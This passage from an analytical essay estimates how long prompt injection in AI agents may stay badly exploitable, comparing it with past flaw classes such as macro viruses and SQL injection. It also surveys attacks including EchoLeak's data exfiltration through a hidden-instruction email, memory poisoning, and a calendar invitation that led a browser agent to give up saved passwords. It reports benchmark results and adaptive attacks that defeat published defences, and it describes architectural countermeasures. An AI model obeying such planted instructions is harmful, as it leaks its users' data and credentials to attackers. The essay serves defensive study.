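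The main calculation uses the bottom row, because it matches the question about AI agents. It leaves out XSS because the same programmers wrote both web flaws into the same websites, and counting them separately would count the web twice among five cases. It keeps SQL injection because the end of that history is better documented. XSS is the longest case, so leaving it out lowers the estimate, and a later check includes it.

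### How to count a case that has not ended

The three cases other than connected devices average 16 years. Connected devices have already been easy to hack for 16 years, so counting them as safe from 2026 leaves the average at 16. Both averages are too low, because the devices will stay easy to hack for longer.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids this mistake. Software researchers have used it too. Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, mentions an earlier study that applied it to bugs in the cores of two operating systems. The method follows the share of cases that are still going and reduces it each time one ends:

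1. All four cases reach year 10, when permission abuse on phones ends. Three of the four continue, so the share is 3/4, or 75%.
2. Connected devices leave the count after year 16, because nobody knows yet how much longer they will last. The share stays at 75%.
3. SQL injection ends in year 17. Only two cases remain in the count by then, and one of them continues, so the share halves to 37.5%.
4. Macro malware ends in year 21. No case remains, so the share falls to zero.

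The halfway point is year 17, when the share first falls to 50% or below. The devices count as a survivor in year 10 and are left out of the calculation after year 16, so the method uses everything known about them without assuming anything about their future.

The share drops to zero in year 21 only because there are so few cases. XSS has already lasted 28 years, so this kind of weakness can last longer than 21. With XSS as a fifth case, the share goes from 80% to 53% to 27% and stays there, and the halfway point moves to year 21.

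### A constant yearly rate

A curve with three steps is too coarse for a forecast. A simpler model assumes that every badly exploitable platform has the same chance of becoming safe each year, however old the problem is. The estimate of that rate is the number of endings divided by the total years observed:

rate = 3 ÷ (10 + 16 + 17 + 21) = 3 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7% a year.

The unfinished case adds its 16 years to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top. The chance that a problem lasts at least s more years is then

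exp(−rate × s),

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. For ten years this is exp(−0.47), or 63%. The halfway point is 0.693 ÷ 0.047, or about 15 years, because exp(−0.693) is one half. The average duration is longer, at 64 ÷ 3 or about 21 years, because a few very long cases pull it up.

Under this model, a problem that has already lasted five years is as likely to last another ten as a brand-new one. That assumption may be wrong. None of the four cases ended before year 10, which makes 40 years in total without an ending. If the rate were 4.7% a year from the start, the chance of that would be exp(−0.047 × 40), or about 15%. This weakly suggests that problems rarely end early, but luck could easily explain it. If problems do rarely end early, the model overestimates the chance that a young platform's problem will end soon.

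The choice of end point matters less than the range for macro malware might suggest.

| End point | Yearly rate | Halfway point, constant rate | Halfway point, Kaplan-Meier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sustained decline | 7.1% | 10 years | 9 years |
| Fix by default | 4.7% | 15 years | 12 years |
| No longer badly exploitable | 4.7% | 15 years | 17 years |

The two lower rows have the same rate only because their years happen to add up to the same total. If we counted Office's first safe default, in 2001, as the end for macros, the halfway point in the middle row would fall from 15 years to 10.

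### How wide four cases leave the estimate

Because of chance, three endings in 64 years could have come from a wide range of yearly rates. At 1.3% a year, we would expect only 0.8 endings, and the chance of three or more would be 5%. At 12.1% a year, we would expect almost 8, and the chance of three or fewer would also be 5%. We take the rates between these two as the plausible range, which is a 90% interval.

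| Chance of lasting at least… | Rate of 12.1% | Rate of 4.7% | Rate of 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 more years | 55% | 79% | 94% |
| 10 more years | 30% | 63% | 88% |
| 20 more years | 9% | 39% | 77% |
| 30 more years | 3% | 25% | 68% |

The halfway point is about 6 years at the highest rate and 54 at the lowest. A problem of this kind will probably last another ten years, but the four histories alone can't justify much confidence in that.

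Errors in the dates matter less than this. The shortest durations the evidence allows for each case give a total of 52 years and a halfway point of 12 years. The longest give a total of 72 years and a halfway point of 17.

Deciding whether a case has ended makes a bigger difference. If banking malware means phones are still badly exploitable, that removes one of the three endings and adds six years, so the rate falls to 2 ÷ 70 and the halfway point rises to 24 years. If connected devices never met the definition, because most of them resist attacks from strangers on the internet, leaving them out raises the rate to 3 ÷ 48 and lowers the halfway point to 11 years.

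### Were these cases chosen because they went badly?

The four histories are well known largely because they caused so much trouble for so long. A weakness that vendors fixed within three years of mass adoption would have left few reports, and hardly anyone would think of it as a precedent, so the sample is biased toward long durations. Adding two such forgotten cases, each lasting three years, would bring the count to 5 endings in 70 years and lower the halfway point from 15 years to 10.

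People can also overlook a long case, such as password phishing, when it is so familiar that nobody thinks of it as a problem that can end. According to APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), Google began giving its employees physical login keys in about 2010 and has reported no employee logins stolen by phishing since. Most companies still rely on passwords because so many of their older systems do.

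One way to test the choice of histories is to add others that share the underlying flaw, however long they lasted. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by a member of Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, groups prompt injection with earlier cases where systems confused content with commands, including SQL injection, XSS, macros, telephone signalling and memory corruption. Windows 95 and browser plug-ins are also useful to add because they ended differently, with the product being replaced or removed.

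**Telephone signalling.** AT&T's phone network carried its commands on the same channel as callers' voices. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could therefore call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right tone. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but each measure stopped only particular tricks. SS7, a new system that put the commands on a separate channel, became standard in the 1980s. The fix took about 20 years, counted from the first abuse because the telephone itself was much older.

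**Windows 95.** Any program on Windows 95 could change almost any file, because the system had to run software written for its predecessors. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes how viruses adapted to antivirus software. Early viruses attached themselves to the end of a program, so antivirus software looked for files that had grown. The Chernobyl virus then hid in unused gaps inside files and infected an estimated 60 million computers. Microsoft never repaired the design, and instead moved its users to Windows NT, a different system whose descendant, Windows XP, became the mainstream version in the early 2000s. That took about 8 years from 1995, or closer to 20 from the first PCs with the same design. The 8-year figure may be too short, since XP also had serious security problems.

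**Memory corruption**, which includes memory overflows, is common in programs written in languages such as C. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) describe decades of defences that attackers kept getting around. They see only two lasting solutions: proving mathematically that the code is correct, or using a language that rules out such errors.

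Android shows that the second solution can work on a large scale. Around 2019, its developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024) and below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the smaller share is not just the result of other flaws becoming more common. Rust does not prevent every memory flaw, and AI agents have helped find some in the language's own standard library (Bae, 2026, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*).

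How long memory corruption lasted depends on what counts as the end. The flaws still exist in 2026, at least 31 years after home computers began to go online in large numbers. But by about 2010, the main operating systems had switched on protections that put most such attacks beyond an ordinary criminal's skill on up-to-date machines. About 15 years is the better figure by the definition used for the other cases.

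**Browser plug-ins.** Adobe's Flash, which ran games and video inside web pages, was common by about 2000 and had a steady supply of flaws for criminals to exploit. Adobe kept patching it until the end of 2020, when it ended support, and browser makers removed it. By then websites could do most of the same things without a plug-in. Flash stayed easy to hack for up to 20 years, or a few years less if the period ended when browsers began asking users before running it.

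These four dates are rougher than the others, but together they add 63 years and four endings. The rate becomes 7 endings in 127 years, or 5.5% a year, which puts the halfway point at 13 years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the halfway point stays at 17 years.

| Version of the calculation | Endings | Years observed | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3 | 64 | 15 years |
| Phones still badly exploitable | 2 | 70 | 24 years |
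| Without connected devices | 3 | 48 | 11 years |
| With XSS, unfinished | 3 | 92 | 21 years |
| With two forgotten three-year cases | 5 | 70 | 10 years |
| With the four added cases | 7 | 127 | 13 years |
| The same, with memory corruption unfinished | 6 | 143 | 17 years |

With eight cases, the 90% interval for the halfway point narrows to between 7 and 27 years. The real uncertainty is greater, because macros, plug-ins and memory flaws often affected the same Windows computers, so their histories are not independent, and because the added cases are also famous for going badly. Adding them therefore can't correct the bias towards long durations, but it does make it less likely that the original four were an unusual selection even among famous failures.

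The main estimate of 4.7% a year is still a sensible base rate. Most alternative estimates put the halfway point between 10 and 21 years. The strongest reason to choose a figure below 15 years is that weaknesses that were fixed quickly are missing from the record.

### Why not use the thousands of bugs that researchers have timed?

Individual bugs would give a much larger sample. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox. They used the record of changes to each program to estimate when a flaw entered the code and when developers removed it. The average flaw lasted about four years, and half lasted less than three. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

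A constant rate described these lifetimes well for up to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. That shows the formula can work for individual software flaws, but not whether it works for whole vulnerability classes. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), however, found that such models did not fit its data on bugs in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system.

Four years would be a poor forecast for AI agents anyway, because a class of vulnerability lasts longer than the individual bugs in it if programmers keep adding new bugs while they fix old ones.

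Both processes happened at once in OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter found 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 were already in the version the study started with, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. Reports of these old flaws fell by about half between the first and second halves of the study, so the original code was becoming safer, but later versions had introduced the other 53 vulnerabilities.

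Bug lifetimes are more useful for estimating how quickly flaws disappear once developers stop adding new ones. If flaws last 4.1 years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share left after t years is exp(−t ÷ 4.1), or about 30% after five years and 9% after ten. Google uses the same reasoning to explain Android's progress. In 2024 most of the code was still in unsafe languages, but it was getting older and developers kept finding its flaws, while new code added very few. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, caught before release, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is clearly very large.

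SQL injection roughly fits this pattern, since it declined about five years after safe defaults began to spread. A vulnerability class can therefore fade within a decade of an effective default, even if nobody rewrites all the old software. Connected devices are an exception because many never get patched.

Studies of bugs also help explain why harm often starts late. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, even though 77% of the flaws found first were old enough to affect earlier versions too. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to become familiar with a program, and that this familiarity matters more at first than the quality of the code.

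Whole platforms have gone much longer without mass harm. Second Thoughts notes that personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, but viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years later. In the histories above, the gap between mass adoption and mass harm was about one year for phones, four for macros, six for connected devices and at least seven for the two web flaws. A new platform's first few years without mass harm are therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

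## Where do AI agents stand on the same timeline in late 2026?

AI agents reached mass adoption in 2026 without a structural fix for prompt injection, but the weakness has not yet caused any known mass harm. Researchers regularly hijack agents in tests, and criminals have started to try. The closest match among the earlier platforms is Office between 1995 and 1999, after the first macro virus had spread but before Melissa.

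### When agents reached ordinary users

Programmers adopted agents first. Coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them and run commands, spread quickly in 2025. Microsoft said in July 2025 that 20 million people had used GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, though many of them only let it complete lines of code. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that 428 of about 46,500 published code packages included a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the developers had uploaded by accident. This is limited evidence of how common Claude Code has become.

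Consumers followed in the autumn of 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. Some will have tried it once and left, but even a fifth would be two million users. OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month.

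The best date for mass adoption is therefore 2026, because most of the people now connecting an agent to their inbox have no training in spotting an attack. The date is arguably 2025 if programmers count as ordinary users.

### Five ways into an agent

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a worker's email, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with private documents and follow the instructions. Copilot then put private information into a web address that the worker's browser loaded automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

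A second attack on Copilot used its long-term memory. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) explains why such attacks are harder to stop. A stranger's document plants a rule in the assistant's memory, and in a later session the assistant may treat that rule as trusted guidance. A defence that restricts what strangers' documents can do no longer applies, because the rule now seems to come from the assistant's own notes. Fixing this requires separate controls on what the assistant may store and reuse.

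Perplexity's first repairs to its Comet browser in 2025 had failed. In another test, described by Check Point Research, researchers used a single calendar invitation to make Comet give up a user's saved passwords. The attackers did not need a password to start, because the browser was working inside sessions where the user had already logged in.

Check Point Research found two flaws in Claude Code, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. One let a setting hidden in a project file run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, before the programmer had seen the file. The other let an attacker route the programmer's session through the attacker's server, which could capture access keys and expose a whole team's workspace. Both flaws now have patches, but several other coding agents load and trust project files automatically.

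The last case comes from July 2026, when four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes Manifold Security's attack on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a person had made the click, so any other browser extension could fake one. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. The fix is simple in principle because browsers already mark which clicks are genuine.

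The flaws in Claude Code and Claude for Chrome were ordinary software bugs, which a vendor can find and patch one at a time. EchoLeak, the memory attack and the calendar invitation all relied on a model following instructions in text from a stranger, and no patch has removed that weakness.

All five were demonstrations. The closest things to an outbreak were two self-spreading programs that involved coding tools. Months after the Claude Code patches, one planted itself in Claude Code and similar agents as it moved between machines. The other, GlassWorm, copied itself into software that connects agents to outside services, in more than 150 code repositories. Both did real damage to developers, but they spread mainly as malicious code, and neither shows that prompt injection works on a large scale.

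### How often do attacks work on current models?

The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the tests run before the model's release in September. One set of results comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan collected attacks that people had written in public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked on several models. It tried them in 37 scenarios, where an attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as by stealing data or sending money.

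| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Best rival (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other rivals | – | – | 24–53% |

These attackers used ready-made text that anyone could copy, and they did not adapt it to the model they were attacking. The bottom row is worrying because fifteen tries with such text hijacked many leading models a quarter to a half of the time. Finished products may do better because companies often add safeguards around the model.

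Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also reports tests against attackers that learn. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios, using earlier Claude models for practice, then let it make 200 attempts per scenario against the new models. The safeguards in these tests were "probes", which inspect text from web pages and files before the model acts on it. For the browser tests, Anthropic instead reused attacks developed against an older model, and added a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions.

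| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Success per attempt, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by mouse and screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

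The same model can seem almost immune to attack or very easy to hack, depending on the attacker and the task. Anthropic calls the coding tests deliberately generous to the attacker, who practised on the exact scenarios. A real criminal rarely knows how the victim has set up an agent, and each failed attempt adds to the risk of getting caught. The browsing result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, an attacker would still have about a one in three chance of failing 1,100 times in a row.

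Anthropic's safety measures caused most of the failures in coding. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks as if it might help with hacking, a filter hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, while Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks that it handled itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the filter may have sent Opus 4.8 the most dangerous requests. It makes no difference to the user which model an attacker fooled.

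Academic tests show a similar gap between ready-made attacks and persistent attackers. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a defence that researchers at three universities trained into small models. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected model.

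The researchers also compared two automated tools for generating training attacks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282, but the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In the worst case, it was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. Many of the extra attacks were probably the same few tricks in different words. A vendor's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret.

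Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, found the same problem in public benchmarks. They classified attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether the malicious text is visible to the user and whether it takes effect only after a later event. Most of the nine benchmarks covered only a small part of the possibilities. Together, they still left out 13% of the possible pairings of attack features. The researchers also generated new variants of 40 selected test cases, and some succeeded where the originals had failed.

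### Are newer models safer?

Anthropic's newer models mostly resist known attacks better. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try against Claude Opus 4.6 when it was operating a computer by mouse and screen. Within 200 tries, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic also used 14 scenarios in September, when Fable 5.1 failed in only two. If the tests were otherwise comparable, the share of scenarios that an attacker could break with safeguards on fell from 57% to 14% in seven months.

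Attackers improved too. In the February test, no attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding succeeded, even after 200 attempts. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts on the newer Opus 5 without probes, and in 18% with them. The difference is more likely because the earlier attacker was not good enough to find Opus 4.6's weaknesses than because Opus 5 is a weaker model.

Progress has also been uneven from one release to the next. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers in Norway, points out that the system card also shows the model and its safeguards getting worse at blocking prompt injection. These findings can both be true because the system card covers several tests. The most capable models are also not always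 the safest. In the September browsing test without safeguards, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was hijacked in 0.28% of attempts, about a tenth of the rate for Fable 5.1.

There is less public evidence about other companies' models. The Gray Swan results suggest that most are well behind Anthropic's, but Anthropic published the comparison and left out models that had been targets in recent competitions. Leaving them out was reasonable, because attackers had tailored their text to those models. The figures also describe Fable 5.1, which Anthropic replaced with Fable 5.2 in November.

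### Why a 1% success rate is still serious

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Cutting the success rate to 0.1% per attempt helps, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so attackers may offset a tenfold drop in the success rate by sending ten times as many.

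The formula exaggerates what one attacker can do to one well-defended agent, because real attempts are not independent. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction once will probably ignore it again, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the February test, a 17.8% chance of success per try would have risen to 79% after eight independent tries, but the attackers needed up to 200 to get there. In the first coding test, where 2.05% of attempts succeeded, the attacker would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, but broke only 18.

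Assuming that attempts are independent does not exaggerate the danger to a large population of users. Suppose a million agents read the same malicious email and each has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked. The average number of victims is 1,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if they are closely linked, for example because all the agents run the same model, the email may fail everywhere or succeed nearly everywhere, which makes the worst case much larger than it would be with independent attempts.

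### Attacks outside the laboratory

People are already planting instructions for AI agents on the web. Check Point Research cites a study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 such instructions, or roughly one per 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors don't see. Many came from marketers and website owners who wanted an AI model to describe a product more favourably, and others were meant to make the model produce nonsense. Separate research confirmed ten cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys.

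Criminal interest grew during 2026. In May, Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reported that researchers had identified phishing campaigns using indirect prompt injection. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target agents. A market for such tools would let people with little skill attack agents, just as renting botnets let them attack websites.

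The best-known figure comes from Check Point, whose security products inspect the prompts that customers send to AI models and flag malicious ones. Check Point Research found that the number of long prompts flagged rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, while the number of short ones hardly changed. Long prompts are more typical of agents that read web pages and documents, so the company concluded that indirect prompt injection was becoming "more operationally relevant".

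That conclusion is reasonable, but the figure counts detections, and the agent may have ignored the instruction or the product may have blocked it. Some detections may also be researchers' tests or false alarms, and false alarms matter a lot when the rate is so low. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200 would produce a rate of 0.5% with no attackers. Agents were also reading more outside text during those months, and a long document has more sentences that could set off a detector by mistake. Because the figure is a share of prompts, more customers alone would not raise it, but a different mix of customers or an update to the detector could.

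Check Point describes its findings less carefully in its advertising than in its research. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", which leaves out that the company inferred the prompts were indirect from their length.

Surveys are even weaker evidence. According to Rallies' *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap*, 78% of organisations in another Check Point survey reported "confirmed or suspected" security incidents related to AI in the past year. That wording could cover an employee pasting a secret document into a chatbot, or a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. Security companies also benefit from alarming results, just as AI companies do from reassuring ones.

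A conventional software flaw in Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machines, exposed prompts and keys on roughly 300,000 servers, and a criminal used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Both incidents are serious, but counting them as prompt injection would make it seem that such attacks have already caused mass harm.

### The five dates so far

| Date | Prompt injection |
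|---|---|
| Described | 2022 (indirect version in 2023) |
| Mass harm | not known by December 2026 |
| Structural fix | none in general use |
| Fix by default | none, though some products have partial safeguards on by default |
| Declined | no |

The third row is partly a matter of judgement, because designers can already limit what a hijacked agent can do. But they have not removed the cause of the hijacking. In June 2026, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

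Typical agents are probably still badly exploitable by the definition used for the earlier platforms. The strongest evidence for this is how often ready-made attacks succeeded against most leading models within 15 tries. The strongest evidence against it is Anthropic's browsing test, in which no attack got past the safeguards on Fable 5.1. If other tests confirm that result against attackers who adapt, some products may stop being badly exploitable well before the typical agent does.

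AI agents now have millions of exposed users, a publicly known weakness and no structural fix, as Office did in the late 1990s. The first widespread macro virus, Concept, was almost harmless, and most prompt injections now on the web are no worse than a nuisance or advertising. Defenders in both periods relied heavily on detecting attacks. But agents seem closer to Office in 1995 than in 1998, because macro viruses already made up most reported virus infections by early 1997, and nothing suggests that prompt injection is nearly as common.

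We can be fairly confident that mass harm has not happened yet, because a theft from hundreds of thousands of people would have produced complaints to banks, employers and the police. Smaller thefts would be easier to miss, since a hijacked agent uses its owner's accounts and its actions can look like the owner's own. The length of this stage is much harder to predict, because the earlier platforms took from one year to at least seven to go from mass adoption to mass harm.

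## Can prompt injection be fixed the way SQL injection was?

Prompt injection probably can't be fixed that way inside the language model. Nobody has made a model ignore instructions in the text it reads as reliably as a database ignores commands in the values passed to a parameterised query. The software around the model can stop a hijacked model from doing damage, and designs that do this have blocked nearly every attack in most tests. But they keep the agent from finishing some of its tasks, and in one test an agent using the best-known design finished none.

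### The NCSC's argument

David C recounted the decline of SQL injection in his NCSC article of December 2025, but his main point was that comparing it with prompt injection is dangerous. His argument has four steps:

1. Past fixes enforced a difference between data and instructions. A database treats the two differently, so a parameterised query can guarantee that it never executes a visitor's input.
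2. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives one long series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one.
3. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.
4. Developers should instead limit what a successful attack can do. If they can't accept the remaining risk, they may need to do without a language model.

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead of a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a company's backup program can read every file. An employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll asks the program to copy the payroll file into her own folder, and it does. The company can fix this by making the program check whether the employee herself is allowed to read the file.

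That check works because the program can identify who is making the request. An agent that reads email has its user's authority, but it can't reliably distinguish the user's requests from those in the inbox. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools you would give the stranger.

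### Did the difference always exist?

The claim about past fixes is most accurate for SQL injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that SQL's grammar lets a database distinguish commands from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar.

Memory overflows fit the claim less well. A computer's memory stores programs and data as the same kind of numbers, and most processors would run data as a program until engineers added a way to keep the two apart. David C's own example, a feature of ARM processors that tags memory with its purpose, was also added later. AT&T likewise added a separation later, when it moved its signals off the voice channel. The lack of a boundary inside today's language models therefore doesn't prove that nobody can build one.

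A harder problem is that users want agents to follow some of the instructions they read. Nobody wants a database to execute a customer's name, but a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and an agent that ignores it can't buy anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the checkout example and adds that an agent may be right to trust an instruction in a website's own menus but not the same instruction in a customer review. Even if outside text were perfectly labeled, the agent would still have to decide which of the instructions in it to follow.

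### Can a model represent the difference?

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has different numbers as an instruction than as data. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better, with no loss of performance. They also resisted standard injection tests better, even though the researchers had not trained them for safety.

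Current models may lack a built-in distinction between data and instructions, but ASIDE shows that a model can have one. Its rotated embeddings only give the model a clearer signal, which the model must still learn to use. A database cannot execute a value in a parameterised query, whereas a model with rotated embeddings is only less likely to follow an instruction in its data.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and do not enforce a separation between them. Part of the proof is that training on a finite set of examples can't guarantee that a model will treat every phrasing of an instruction alike, because there are infinitely many phrasings. The paper recommends designs that enforce a separation, which the proof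 does not cover.

The same paper compares prompt injection to memory overflows, which took decades of layered defences to contain. That comparison makes the NCSC's conclusion less bleak, because memory flaws stopped being badly exploitable even though no one fully fixed them, and the same could happen to prompt injection.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can do harm through the values an agent passes to its tools. For example, a forged invoice with an attacker's account number contains no hidden instruction, but an agent that pays it sends the money to the attacker.

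### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train an ordinary model to prefer instructions from trusted sources. Two well-known methods, StruQ and SecAlign, both place special markers around the user's request and the outside data. A filter removes any copies of those markers from the data, so that an attacker can't forge them. The methods differ in how they train the model:

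- StruQ trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it.
- SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the trusted instruction over one that follows the injected instruction, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains.

In early tests, the defence in *SecAlign* (2024) stopped simpler, hand-written attacks. Attacks that a computer had optimised against the model succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on two undefended models. SecAlign cut the success rate of these attacks to less than a quarter of the rate with StruQ.

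*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested both methods and found that optimised attacks worked much better than the original tests had suggested. Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests in which attacks on SecAlign succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this kind. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers from a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, from three automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated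 methods proposed a text, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next attempt.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | mark the outside text or repeat the user's request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| StruQ | training | near zero | every case tested |
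| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | training | 2% | 96% |

Filters that try to detect malicious text did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, so they gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, feedback that a criminal would not normally get. Their success rates therefore overstate what an attacker of ordinary skill could do alone, although such an attacker could copy a text that works once somebody else has found it.

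The defences were also research prototypes on older models. Training may work better than these results suggest, since Claude Fable 5.1 resisted every attack that it handled itself in one of Anthropic's coding tests. But a low attack success rate in a test does not guarantee that the next attack will fail, whereas the protection from a parameterised query does not depend on what the attacker types.

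### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

The best reply to the NCSC's argument is that the boundary can be outside the model. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that assumes an attacker can fool any model that reads outside text. It extends Willison's earlier dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text.

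A task from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues shows how it works. You ask an agent to send today's schedule to your boss, John Doe. Suppose an attacker has sent you a calendar invitation with a hidden order to forward your login codes. CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, would handle the task roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only your request. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, tidies up the entries and emails the result to john.doe@company.com.
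2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the calendar entries and tags them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, tidies up the entries. It may obey the hidden order, but all it can do is return text.
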